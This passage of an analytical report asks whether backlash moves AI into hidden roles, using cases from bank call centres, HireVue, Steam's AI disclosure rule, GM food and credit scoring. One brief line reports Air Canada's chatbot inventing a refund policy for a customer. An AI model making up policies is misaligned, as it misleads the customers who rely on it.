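In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, which staff disputed. By late August the bank had reversed the cuts. Information Age reports that the bank called the decision to cut the jobs an "error" and that the union credited the reversal to weeks of pressure from workers. According to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank conceded that it had not adequately considered "all relevant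 business considerations". It let the 45 workers choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving.

The bank reversed the job cuts but not its decision to use a bot. It is also hard to tell how much the protest influenced the reversal. If the bot had not reduced the work enough, the bank needed the staff anyway. But it admitted the mistake only when the Finance Sector Union had disputes with it before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, with a further hearing due on 25 August. The union was gathering evidence about heavier workloads and jobs lost to offshoring and AI.

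This dispute bears on whether backlash pushes AI into roles that are harder to oversee. The union had power because the bank was dismissing people, not because customers could hear the bot. It could have fought the same 45 job cuts if the bank had used the AI behind the scenes to make its agents faster. Klarna's method leaves less to fight because when a company shrinks by not replacing people who leave, nobody receives a dismissal to dispute, whether or not the AI doing their work is visible.

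### Why disliked bots stay

Nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, about four times the rate for AI in general. *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) takes this finding from a report by Qualtrics, which sells survey software. It also cites a forecast by the chief executive of Zendesk that chatbots may handle 80% of digital customer-service conversations within five years. Zendesk sells customer-service software, so this is a vendor's forecast about its own market. Klarna's figure of two-thirds is a better guide to what one enthusiastic company has done.

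Small blames companies that measure success by how many customers they keep from reaching human agents. By that measure, a customer who gives up in frustration counts as a success. Unlike the people in the disclosure experiments, such a customer cannot easily punish the company. Someone asking a bank about a wrong fee, for example, is already a customer, and changing banks over a bad chat is a lot of trouble.

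Cost savings don't fully explain why companies adopt these systems. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the expected return. Yet 64% of the executives said they had invested in some technologies before they clearly understood the value, because of the risk of falling behind. A company with that worry may keep a bot that customers dislike even if it saves little money.

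Companies sometimes remove a visible system. McDonald's stopped using AI to take drive-through orders after three years of trials, during which the system tried to add bacon to ice cream and gave one customer an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. Air Canada had to pay a customer $880 after its chatbot made up a refund policy, even though the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. Customers in both cases could trace the mistake to a particular exchange with the AI, which made complaining easier.

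*When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025), by the consultancy Bain, makes the clearest case for moving AI behind a human agent. It measures how willing US banking and telecoms customers were to recommend a company after dealing with it online. Scores averaged between 40 and 50 for simple tasks but were close to or below zero for complex ones. These figures cover apps and websites as well as bots, and Bain attributes part of the problem to login failures and confusing screens. Bain argues that customers who hear "no" from a human agent grumble and eventually move on, but that most people won't accept the same answer from a bot. It recommends using bots for simple requests and sending difficult ones to a person with an AI co-pilot.

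That advice fits the first half of the displacement claim, since it treats objections to visible AI as a reason to use AI less visibly. If the co-pilot suggests refusing a refund and the agent passes the refusal on without much checking, the customer gets the AI's answer from a person and, by Bain's reasoning, is more likely to accept it. An agent with the time and authority to overrule the co-pilot would give the customer more power than a bot does, so the effect on oversight depends on whether the agent has both. Bain doesn't count how many companies have made this change, and Klarna had a co-pilot before it had a chatbot.

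### Public relations

Half of US consumers would prefer to do business with brands that avoid generative AI in messages, advertising and other consumer content, according to an October 2025 survey of 1,539 people by the research and advisory company Gartner (2026). In contrast, 80% of public relations professionals use generative AI at work, according to a survey by Muck Rack, which sells software to them. PRSA, the profession's US association, summarises that survey in *Long Hours, Fewer Reporter Responses, AI Optimization* (2026). Axios' *The AI perception bubble* cites both figures and warns communications staff that they may overlook the public's hostility because everyone around them uses AI.

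Much of this office work ends up in front of the public, so these figures do not necessarily show AI moving from advertisements into less visible roles. In a separate survey of 564 professionals in December 2025, Muck Rack (2026) found that 76% used generative AI, almost the same as a year earlier. Of those users, 86% used it for editing, 76% for research, 74% for writing and 68% for strategy and planning. Research and planning are back-end uses, but the public still reads a press release that AI wrote, without a label saying so. Writing was about as common as research, so there is no sign here of a retreat from public-facing work, although one survey cannot show whether the balance has changed over time.

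Gartner's figure is also limited because it measures what people say they prefer, and a shopper may not act on that preference when the other brand is cheaper. Gartner advises companies to label AI rather than hide it, and to let customers opt out.

More companies seem to be preparing material so that chatbots will find it and mention it in their answers. In the survey that PRSA summarises, 73% of professionals thought this was at least somewhat important to their strategy. The practice is less visible because people who read those answers may not know that a public relations firm helped to shape them. However, companies want this influence because so many people use chatbots, not because of the backlash.

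Objections can also reduce hidden use of AI. In July 2026 viewers accused the YouTuber Hank Green of having ChatGPT write a script, because some of the wording sounded like it. Axios reports that Green denied this but acknowledged relying on AI too much for research, a use viewers could not see, and published a personal policy that restricts his use of AI. This is a single case, and someone whose income depends on an audience's trust has more reason to respond this way than a bank does.

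### HireVue and the scoring of faces

HireVue sells video interview software in which applicants record their answers and an algorithm scores them for the employer. Applicants see the camera but not the scoring, so this was a back-end use even while the company was analysing their faces.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator (EPIC, 2019). EPIC objected that HireVue used a secret algorithm to assess job applicants by their appearance, and that the company falsely denied using facial recognition. HireVue claimed to measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence" and "cognitive ability". EPIC (2021) calls the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

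HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. The company's own statement, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), gives accuracy as the reason. HireVue's research had found that visual analysis was far less closely related to job performance than other parts of the assessment, and language analysis had improved so much that adding faces made little difference to the predictions. The company continued to score what applicants said, and Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that it also still used intonation and behaviour.

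HireVue's timing is consistent with dropping facial analysis because of public pressure or because it added little accuracy. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, published by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, dates the change to March 2020, four months after EPIC's complaint. HireVue called the removal proactive, but according to EPIC it also acknowledged the public outcry. Both reasons may have contributed, because a feature that adds little accuracy and attracts a complaint to a federal regulator is easy to give up. The case does not show what HireVue would have done if facial analysis had predicted job performance well.

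Whatever HireVue's main reason, this case is poor evidence for displacement. Critics had attacked a hidden analysis of applicants' faces, and the company removed it. HireVue already scored applicants' language, so it did not introduce that scoring to escape the criticism, though language counted for more once the facial analysis was gone. The case better fits the rival explanation that hidden systems can also draw backlash when they are exposed.

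Applicants gained little power from the change. Before it, they knew that a camera was recording them but could not see how the algorithm turned the recording into a score. Roughly ten months after the change, HireVue told them that new assessments ignored their faces, but they had to take the company's word for it. Zuloaga's statement offered them no way to see or challenge a score. A rejected applicant can also more easily understand and object to a computer scoring facial expressions than one scoring word choice.

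Outside experts gained more. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), founded by Cathy O'Neil, who is known for a book criticizing algorithms. ORCAA examined one ready-made assessment for early-career candidates and concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) directed readers to HireVue for the full report, so people outside the company could read an examination that HireVue had not done itself. But HireVue had chosen the auditor, and the conclusion about fairness did not settle EPIC's other objection, that nobody had proved the tools could measure what HireVue claimed.

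## Video games on Steam: a disclosure rule for what players see

Steam is the largest online shop for PC games. Since January 2024 its owner, Valve, has required game developers to disclose their use of generative AI, meaning systems that produce pictures, text, sound or code. Buyers can read the disclosure before they pay. In January 2026, after some developers had complained about the label, Valve narrowed the rule to AI whose results players see or hear. A studio can now avoid the label by using AI only behind the scenes, so the change is a useful test of the displacement claim.

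### The rule of 2024

The rule began as a relaxation of Steam's policy on AI. In 2023 a developer said that Steam would not accept any game that used AI, and Valve replied that its reviews followed copyright law. PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI* reports that in January 2024 Valve announced it would release "the vast majority of games that use" AI, provided that developers answered questions about it on the form they submit before release.

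The form separates pre-generated content, which AI helps make during development, from live-generated content, which AI makes during play, such as a character's improvised replies. Developers promise that neither contains anything illegal or infringing. For live-generated content, they must also describe the safeguards that stop the AI from producing illegal material, and players can use an in-game menu to report when those safeguards fail.

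Valve told developers that it would show much of their answer on the game's store page, according to TweakTown's *Valve will now allow games with AI-generated content to be released*. The label is therefore a short text in the developer's own words, under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure", and ranges from a single vague phrase to a detailed explanation. Valve says on its *Content Survey* page that staff compare the answers with the game before release. Staff can see the finished pictures but not how the studio made them, so the label's accuracy depends mostly on the developer's honesty.

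The number of labels has grown quickly. The first three columns of figures below come from GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, which took them from SteamDB, an independent database of Steam's catalogue. The last column is the difference.

| Year of release | Games released | With an AI label | Share with a label | Without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% | 16,194 |
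| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% | 16,493 |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% | 17,243 |

An earlier count in Tom's Hardware's *1 in 5 Steam games released in 2025 use generative AI* also put the 2025 share at about a fifth. Some researchers find roughly half that, so the level depends on how games are counted, but every count shows a steep rise. The number of games without a label has barely increased, so labelled games account for about nine-tenths of the growth in releases since 2025.

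Visible AI has therefore not shrunk on Steam by number of titles, but its share of sales is smaller than its share of releases. *Three years of AI on Steam*, by a blogger called fragwyz, examined all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026 and estimated sales from the number of reviews. Labelled games made up about a third of new releases by mid-2026, but only 10% to 27% of estimated sales in the preceding months, and one or two hits could change that share considerably.

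### What players and developers complain about

*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) gives the fullest account of players' objections. For this part of the study, three coders sorted the comments in 600 reviews that mention AI, deliberately chosen to include more negative reviews than positive ones.

Many reviewers took AI content as a sign that nobody had cared about the game. They pointed to hands with extra fingers, robotic voices and translations that no one seemed to have proofread. After spotting AI pictures, they began to doubt the music and the writing too. Others objected on principle, and some voted against games they had enjoyed because they thought that AI takes work from artists or copies their pictures without permission.

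Players also complained about dishonesty. They compared developers' statements with what they saw in the game, and one used an archive of old web pages to show that a developer had not always disclosed its use of AI. But some reviewers praised AI, especially when it let characters hold a conversation, and a few criticised developers for not using it to fix a bad translation.

Keeping AI to early sketches would end the complaints about extra fingers but, as at Klarna, not those about lost work.

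Developers complain that the label alone brings bad reviews, however little AI a game contains. Their best-known spokesman is Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which runs an online shop that competes with Steam. In late 2025 he argued that such labels make no sense because AI will be part of nearly all future game production. By June 2026 he was calling the label a "Scarlet Letter", as Koselke (2026) reports in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*.

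### Does the label cause the bad reviews?

Bazzaz and Cooper also compared 166,745 English-language reviews of 5,970 labelled games with 341,447 reviews of 5,186 games that use *procedural generation*, an older technique in which a program builds levels or landscapes from rules a designer wrote. Players generally like this technique. Steam reviewers must either recommend a game or not, and they recommended the labelled games 68.4% of the time and the procedural games 86.3% of the time.

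The gap varies a great deal between types of game.

| Reviews of | Labelled AI games, recommended | Procedural games, recommended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 68.4% | 86.3% | 17.9 |
| Paid games | 78.9% | 86.9% | 8.0 |
| Free games | 50.1% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| Unfinished games on early sale | 77.8% | 85.8% | 8.0 |
| Finished games | 65.7% | 86.8% | 21.1 |
| Action games | 60.3% | 87.8% | 27.5 |
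| Adventure games | 80.5% | 82.8% | 2.3 |

The AI games in the table all carry the same kind of label, but the gap ranges from 2 to 33 points, which suggests that the games themselves matter a lot. After controlling for price, early sale and how long the reviewer had played, Bazzaz and Cooper still found that the odds of a recommendation were 37% lower for labelled games, with a much larger drop for free ones. But they did not control for genre, budget or artwork quality. Labelled games are cheaper on average and more often casual, and a small team that can't afford an artist may not be able to afford much testing either.

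Bazzaz and Cooper's own figures give another reason for doubt. Only 4.7% of the reviews of labelled games mention AI. Those reviews are harsh, with 49.5% recommending the game, but they are too few to explain the gap. Without them, the recommendation rate for labelled games would rise only from 68.4% to about 69.3%, still 17 points below the rate for procedural games. Some of the other reviewers may have disliked the AI without saying so, but it is at least as likely that many simply thought the game was poor.

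The choice of comparison also matters, because procedural games are not typical of Steam. Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, compared labelled games with the whole catalogue and found nothing unusual about the labelled games' ratings. In their sample, the median labelled game had 85.9% positive reviews. Both co-founded AI companies, one of which sells planning tools to game developers, so they have an interest in that result. Their median also counts every game equally, while Bazzaz and Cooper's main figures count every review equally and so give popular games more weight.

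Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, used a closer comparison group. They collected 50,153 reviews of 602 games. The unlabelled games came from the same categories as the labelled ones and had between 30 and 5,000 reviews each. They then searched the negative reviews for words linked to criticism of AI, using only games with at least 30 negative reviews, which left 70 labelled games and 19 unlabelled ones.

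Such words appeared at a rate of 22.3% in negative reviews of the labelled games and 17.2% in those of the unlabelled games. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 points lower to 13 points higher for labelled games, so there may be no difference. The rate for unlabelled games is so high because the word list includes "lazy", "soulless" and "sloppy", which players used about bad games long before generative AI. On a separate measure of emotional tone, where higher is more positive, reviews of labelled games scored clearly lower, at 69 compared with 75 for the others. Wiesinger and colleagues do not claim that the label caused either difference.

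To isolate the label's effect, a researcher would need to compare the same game with and without it. Games labelled after release come close to allowing this. Among labelled games with significant revenue, fragwyz found that 22% had added the label after release, in one case 20 months later. A researcher could use the Kickstarter study's method to test whether opinion of these games fell when the label appeared. But a developer may add the label just when players have caught it hiding its use of AI, and the anger could then come from the concealment. Until someone runs that test, the experiments on disclosure are better evidence for the developers' complaint than the Steam reviews are.

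### What changed in January 2026

The 2024 form asked about "any kind of content (art/code/sound/etc)" that AI had helped to make during development. Read literally, this covered even a few lines of code from a chatbot. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* reports that Valve acknowledges on the new form that many development environments have built-in AI tools. Valve tells developers that "efficiency gains" from those tools are not the concern. According to the longest extract, in GamingOnLinux (2026), developers must disclose AI content that ships with the game and that players consume. The examples given are artwork, sound, narrative and translation, and no longer include code.

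The new form is more explicit than the old one in one respect, because it specifically mentions AI content on the store page and in marketing materials, according to VGC's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules*. It also keeps a separate question about content that AI generates during play.

A hypothetical studio uses AI for three jobs: a coding assistant writes part of the program, an image generator produces concept sketches that only staff see, and the same generator makes the final backgrounds.

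| Use of AI | Under the 2024 wording | Under the 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Disclose | No disclosure |
| Concept sketches that stay in the office | Disclose on a literal reading, though developers were unsure | No disclosure |
| Final backgrounds | Disclose | Disclose |

The backgrounds are the only reason this studio's page still has the label. Suppose the studio expects $200,000 in sales and the label costs it 10% of that, or $20,000. A painter would make the backgrounds for $15,000. Under the old wording, hiring the painter would not have removed the label, because the AI used for code and sketches still counted. Under the new wording, hiring the painter does remove it, so the studio gains $5,000 by replacing the AI work that players see and still using AI for the code and sketches.

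The rewritten rule also affects a studio that has no AI artwork. Under the old rule, using a coding assistant alone would have put the label on the studio's page, at the same cost of $20,000. Now the studio can use the assistant without a label. If players punish the label, the new rule gives studios a reason both to cut visible AI and to add hidden AI. Cutting visible AI is partly what the players wanted, since an artist gets paid.

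A remake of *Tomb Raider* shows where Valve's new rule is hard to apply. Its developer, Crystal Dynamics, disclosed on Steam that it had used AI for early exploration and temporary content, and that people had "either replaced or refined" the results. Many players swore never to buy the game. The studio then told Eurogamer that everything in the finished game would be "human-crafted". Techdirt's *'Tomb Raider' Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026) points out that, if so, the studio didn't have to disclose anything. But AI images that artists refined rather than replaced arguably still ship with the game. Other studios could easily conclude that they should disclose no more than Valve requires.

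### Why Valve changed the rule

Bazzaz and Cooper write that backlash caused Steam to quietly revise its policy. By backlash they seem to mean developers' complaints about players' reactions. They cite PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* for the revision, but that article does not attribute it to backlash. It mentions Sweeney's criticism, then gives a simpler reason. Software makers have put generative AI into nearly every program that professionals use, so developers could no longer tell whether they had to disclose a Photoshop feature or a marketing spreadsheet. 80 Level's *Steam has clarified its rules on the use of AI* does connect the revision with a controversy, but as its own inference.

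The rewrite came within about two months of Sweeney's remarks, which fits the backlash explanation. Its content fits less well, because Valve kept the labels that Sweeney wanted removed, and studios still have to disclose AI artwork, the kind of AI content players complain about most. According to fragwyz, the labels that developers added to older games also cluster around the date of the rewrite, so the new form seems to have prompted some developers to disclose more.

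Valve's own wording supports the explanation that AI tools had become universal, but surveys suggest that "universal" is too strong. The main figures on developers' use follow.

- In the 2025 survey by the Game Developers Conference, the industry's main professional gathering, 52% worked at companies that used generative AI, according to VGC.
- In the conference's 2026 survey of more than 2,300 people, 36% used AI tools in their own work, as Madanamootoo and Alla report.
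- In a GamesIndustry.biz survey of 826 people, shortly after the rewrite, 30.6% said that their studio used generative AI to some extent and 66.1% said that it did not.

The last figure comes from PC Gamer's *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs*. Most of those respondents worked at studios with fewer than 50 people, and only 9.1% reported using AI to generate code. Almost all professional software may include AI features that most developers don't use, or at least don't admit to using.

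One question is about companies, another is about individuals, and the surveys reached different people, so these figures cannot be used to measure change over time. The apparent fall from 52% to 31% does not mean that use declined, and nothing here shows that hidden use grew after January 2026. If it did, better coding tools would be an obvious alternative explanation.

Developers as a group weren't asking for the change, either. In the GamesIndustry.biz survey, 88.4% wanted Valve to require disclosure, and more opposed limiting it to content that players consume (48.7%) than supported the limit (32.1%). This is partly because 78.1% said they never used AI, so a strict rule wouldn't affect them. One respondent who did disclose AI use expected players to stop caring and said "then we won't disclose it anymore".

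The two explanations also depend on each other. If the label had no downside, few developers would mind whether using Photoshop required it. If nearly every game carried the label because of some minor tool, players would learn little from it. The spread of AI tools is probably the main reason for the rewrite, and the complaints probably made it more urgent, but Valve has not said enough for anyone to be sure.

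### Who can still check

Steam no longer requires developers to tell players about AI used in code and concept art, the uses players are least able to detect. In a game's artwork, players can look for signs of AI themselves, such as the wrong number of fingers, which gives them a check beyond the disclosure label. Some reviewers blamed bugs on AI-written code, but people write buggy code too, so without a disclosure those reviewers are guessing.

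Valve is unlikely to take over the checking. At a developer event in October 2026, its representative Tom Giardino said he did not want to be a gatekeeper telling developers which tools to use (Output Lag, *Valve won't ban AI-made games*, 2026). The company is also short of time, and a week later it changed its release rules to clear a backlog of games awaiting approval, many of them made with AI (Dent, *Valve just changed its Steam release rules*, 2026).

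The loss is small compared with the stakes in lending or hiring. A player who dislikes a game can still leave a bad review or ask for a refund, whatever tools the studio used. Concept artists and programmers have more to lose, but a label on a store page never gave them much power over their employers.

### A comparison with genetically modified food

European shoppers rejected genetically modified food in the late 1990s. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece (Mohorčich 2018, *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*). After the British supermarket chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own-brand goods, nearly every large European chain followed. A 2003 EU regulation requires a label on food made from modified crops, and few labelled products reach the shelves.

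The same regulation requires no label on meat, milk or eggs from animals fed modified crops, and European farmers import large amounts of modified soya as feed. The pattern is similar in the United States, which does not have the same law. Mohorčich notes that companies there were much more likely to drop modified crops that people eat directly than those meant for processing or for animals. In both places the technology survived where shoppers did not see it. That does not prove that objections moved it there, because soya was already a cheap and common feed.

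European regulators, however, kept their power over the hidden use of modified crops in animal feed. A company must get authorisation, which includes a safety assessment, before it sells a modified crop as feed, and the feed carries a label for the farmer who buys it. Shoppers can't tell which eggs came from hens that ate it, but the authorities know which crops are on the market and can refuse or withdraw permission. No public authority keeps a similar record of the AI tools that game studios use, so when Valve stopped asking about code, no regulator was collecting that information.

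## Credit scoring: a hidden system that came under detailed rules

American lenders have bought statistical scoring systems since the late 1950s, but most borrowers could not see their own scores until after 2000. Governments still wrote more rules for credit scoring than for most other back-end systems. Early scores were simple arithmetic, not AI in today's sense. Some lenders now use machine learning for the same job, under the same laws.

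### From interviews to points

Before credit scoring, large shops and banks employed credit managers to interview applicants. They asked applicants about their finances and private lives and observed their dress and manner (Kiviat, 2019, *Credit Scoring in the United States*). Lenders also bought reports from credit bureaus, whose agents asked around about a person's debts, drinking and gambling.

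In the 1930s a few firms began awarding points for facts on credit applications, such as occupation, marital status, race and neighbourhood, and lending to anyone whose total passed a threshold. Prejudice persisted in the scoring. Kiviat gives an example in which white applicants received seven points for their race, Hispanic applicants four and black applicants none.

The company behind today's FICO score, Fair, Isaac & Company, wrote to 50 large lenders in the 1950s offering statistical scoring systems. Only one replied, and it received its first scorecards in 1958 (Poon, 2007, *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*). Credit managers resisted because they thought creditworthiness was a matter of character. The historian Josh Lauer says in an interview that they compared scores to gambling odds (Webb-Orenstein, 2017, *Democratizing Credit*). Lauer thinks scoring is fairer in one way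 because it doesn't depend on whether an interviewer likes the applicant. But applicants could explain a job loss or illness to a credit manager, and a score doesn't take that explanation into account.

### Anger or cost?

The move to credit scores began before the public anger about credit reporting, so the anger did not start it. Lauer writes in Financial History (2017) that Americans were "untroubled by credit reporting" until the late 1960s, although they knew that lenders investigated them. By then Fair, Isaac had been selling scorecards for about a decade. The credit bureaus' race to computerise began in 1965, when Credit Data Corporation opened a computerised bureau in Los Angeles. Lauer explains in *Database Panic* that Congress discovered the private databases only afterwards, during hearings about a proposed government one.

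Lenders had good financial reasons to adopt scoring. Kiviat notes that Bank of America took about a week to decide on a credit card application in the early 1970s. Poon puts the cost of developing a custom scorecard at about $32,000, and credit reports cost two or three dollars each. Some scorecards let a lender approve strong applicants without buying a report. At $2.50 a report, a lender would have recovered the scorecard's cost by skipping 12,800 reports.

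Public anger mattered later, through the laws it produced. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 put extra restrictions on reports based on interviews with people who knew the applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 followed hearings about lenders who refused women credit unless a male relative co-signed. *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?* (Ritter, 2012) recounts that many lenders also discounted working women's wages by half or more. When the Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, it distinguished "statistically sound" scoring from every other way of choosing borrowers. Kiviat argues that this distinction pushed lenders towards scores, which helped them answer accusations of discrimination. In 1979, the president of Fair, Isaac told Congress that lenders used scoring in 20% to 30% of credit decisions.

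Cost therefore started the change and the law probably sped it up, though nobody has measured how much each contributed. This partly fits the displacement claim, because objections helped move decisions from an interviewer applicants could meet to a calculation they could not see. But people were objecting to gossip and prejudice rather than to machines, and the same laws that favoured scoring also gave applicants new rights.

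Credit scoring's later growth had other causes. In the 1980s, scores based only on bureau records let banks choose people for unsolicited credit card offers without an application. In 1995 Freddie Mac, a government-backed buyer of home loans, told lenders to use FICO scores because it wanted more consistent decisions. Credit bureaus had also consolidated by then. More than 2,000 operated in the late 1960s, but few could afford computers, and mergers over the next two decades left only three large ones (University of New Hampshire's *A history of credit bureaus in America* (2017)).

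### How a score is built

To build a scorecard, an analyst collects a lender's old loan files and compares what the lender knew when each person applied with how the loan turned out. The lender must first decide what counts as a bad loan, which could mean one missed payment or several. Fair, Isaac's staff photographed handwritten records in branch offices, and women working at home turned them into codes for a few cents each. The first cards required only addition because the clerks who used them had no calculators.

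The following scorecard is invented, but it works in the same way. Suppose the lender's files contain eight good loans for every bad one. The analyst chooses a scale on which each doubling of that ratio adds 20 points:

score = 20 × log₂(good loans per bad loan)

Since 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, everyone starts with 60 points. The analyst then adds or subtracts points according to how each group of borrowers repaid.

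| Characteristic | Group | Good loans per bad loan | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | None | 16 | +20 |
| | One or more | 2 | −40 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Under half | 16 | +20 |
| | Half or more | 4 | −20 |
| Age of oldest account | Five years or more | 11.3 | +10 |
| | Under five years | 5.7 | −10 |
| Recent applications for credit | Two or fewer | 11.3 | +10 |
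| | Three or more | 5.7 | −10 |

A hypothetical applicant has missed no payments, uses 85% of the available credit, opened a first account two years ago and has recently applied for credit four times. The score is 60 + 20 − 20 − 10 − 10 = 40. This means four good loans per bad one, or a 20% chance that the loan goes bad. If the lender accepts only scores of 80 or more, where the chance of a bad loan is about 6% or less, it refuses the application.

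Adding the points this way assumes the characteristics are unrelated, but people who miss payments also tend to use more of their credit. Analysts therefore estimate all the points together to avoid counting the same risk twice.

Rice and Swesnik (2014) give the weights in the FICO score as 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and types of credit. A person cannot learn from these general weights why their own score is low.

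Each early scorecard covered only one lender's customers, so a person had no single score. By 1991 Fair, Isaac had a scoring system at each of the three big credit bureaus, scaled so that the same number meant about the same risk at all three. Borrowers now had a score that different lenders could use.

### Why borrowers could not see their scores

The 1970 act let people see the information in their bureau files, but the score remained secret. A 1996 amendment gave people access to everything in their files but still let bureaus withhold scores, according to Fisher's *Credit score disclosure timeline, 1996-2005*.

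In February 2000 the online lender E-Loan started showing people their FICO scores for free. Its data suppliers soon cut it off at Fair, Isaac's request (American Banker's *Sites Selling Fico Scores Get 40 Million Hits*). Fair, Isaac had enforced clauses in its contracts with the bureaus. A company spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that scores could change by the hour and would mislead people unless a lender explained them as part of a lending decision. The company had long argued that disclosure would compromise its proprietary methods (American Banker's *Bureaus' Shift on Scores May Signal National Disclosure Law*).

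E-Loan's chief executive, Chris Larsen, said the bureaus feared that people would manipulate their scores, but he argued that people would "manage them" instead. The invented scorecard partly supports him, because an applicant who pays off part of a balance gains points but also owes less money, which is what the lender wants.

California passed a disclosure law that year, giving home loan applicants in the state the right to know their credit scores from July 2001. Consumer Reports' *New Law Will Help Consumers Better Understand How Their Credit Score Affects* (2001) noted that no other state gave people this right. Under pressure from this law and from campaigners, Fair, Isaac reversed its position and agreed that people were entitled to their scores. Congress extended the right nationally in 2003.

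| Year | Law | What applicants gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Access to their bureau file, a way to correct it, and the name of the bureau whose report led to a refusal |
| 1974 and 1976 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its amendments | Protection from discrimination, first by sex and marital status and then by race, age and other traits; from 1976, a right to the reasons for a refusal |
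| 2001 | California's disclosure law | Their score, when applying for a home loan |
| 2003 | Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act | A right to buy their score from a bureau, and to receive it free from a mortgage lender that used it |
| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | The score itself in the refusal notice, if the lender used it |

Applicants waited 12 years after the first commercial scorecards for a right to see their files, 18 for a right to know the reasons for a decision and more than 40 for a right to see the score. The public campaign of 2000 made scoring more visible but did not reduce its use. The Federal Trade Commission has explained that some lenders use their own models, so even now the score a person buys may not be the one the lender uses.

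### Who can inspect the models

Bank supervisors have their own reason to examine scoring models, since a bad model can cause large losses. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to keep a list of their models, have them tested by people who had not built them, and compare their predictions with what happened later. The guidance was meant mainly to protect banks and did not cover other lenders. Supervisors also keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so applicants benefit only indirectly.

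Congress has sometimes ordered a more public inspection. The 2003 act required a study of whether scores harmed particular groups. Such a study would have been almost impossible for an outsider, because credit records do not include a person's race and the law generally forbids lenders to ask for it on applications other than mortgages. The Federal Reserve therefore matched 301,536 anonymous credit records with the Social Security Administration's personal data for its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007).

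The Federal Reserve found that people with higher credit scores defaulted less often in every major group. Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than white and Asian people, and the Federal Reserve could not fully explain the gap with the available data. To check whether any characteristic in its own test model was a proxy for race, it rebuilt the model using people of a single race. A characteristic that had merely identified race would have lost its weight in the rebuilt model. The scores hardly changed, so the characteristics did not seem to be proxies for race. A similar test for age showed that the length of credit history was partly a proxy for age, although it also predicted default independently of age.

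The result applies only to scores based on bureau records. The Federal Reserve did not study lenders' own models, which may use other information.

### From a score to a refusal notice

A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also describes ways to choose the reasons, including comparing the refused applicant with people who only just passed.

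On the invented scorecard, two kinds of people score exactly 80, and neither has missed any payments. One uses little of the available credit but has a short history and many recent applications, while the other has the opposite pattern. If the two are equally common, the comparison with the refused applicant is as follows.

| Characteristic | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
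|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Share of credit limit in use | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Recent applications | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The lender would therefore write that the applicant's balances are too high for the credit limits, the credit history is too short and there are too many recent applications. The shortfalls add up to 40, the difference between the applicant's score and the pass mark.

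These reasons are accurate, and they let the applicant check for mistakes in the file. But the lender does not have to reveal the points. The applicant could not tell from the notice that reducing the balances to below half of the limit would raise the score by 40, enough for the application to pass even with the short history and the recent applications.

More complex models make the reasons harder to identify. Suppose a new model subtracts 40 points only from people who both use most of their credit and have a short history, and 30 points for many recent applications. The same applicant loses 70 points. One way to rank the reasons is to change each characteristic alone and see how far the score rises. Another is to split the joint penalty equally, as the popular Shapley values technique does here.

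| Characteristic | Points regained by changing it alone | Points assigned by splitting the joint penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 40 | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | 40 | 20 |
| Recent applications | 30 | 30 |

One method ranks recent applications last and the other ranks them first, and neither calculation is wrong. With three characteristics, the lender can list them all. But the bureau data the Federal Reserve used contained 312, and in a model that combined many of them, the choice of method could determine which four the lender tells the applicant about. Listing the reasons separately also hides the fact that the problem was a combination of characteristics.

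In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for Regulation B, told lenders that using a complex model did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. Lenders can still use such a model if they can explain its results, but applicants have no practical way to check the explanation.

### The Apple Card complaints

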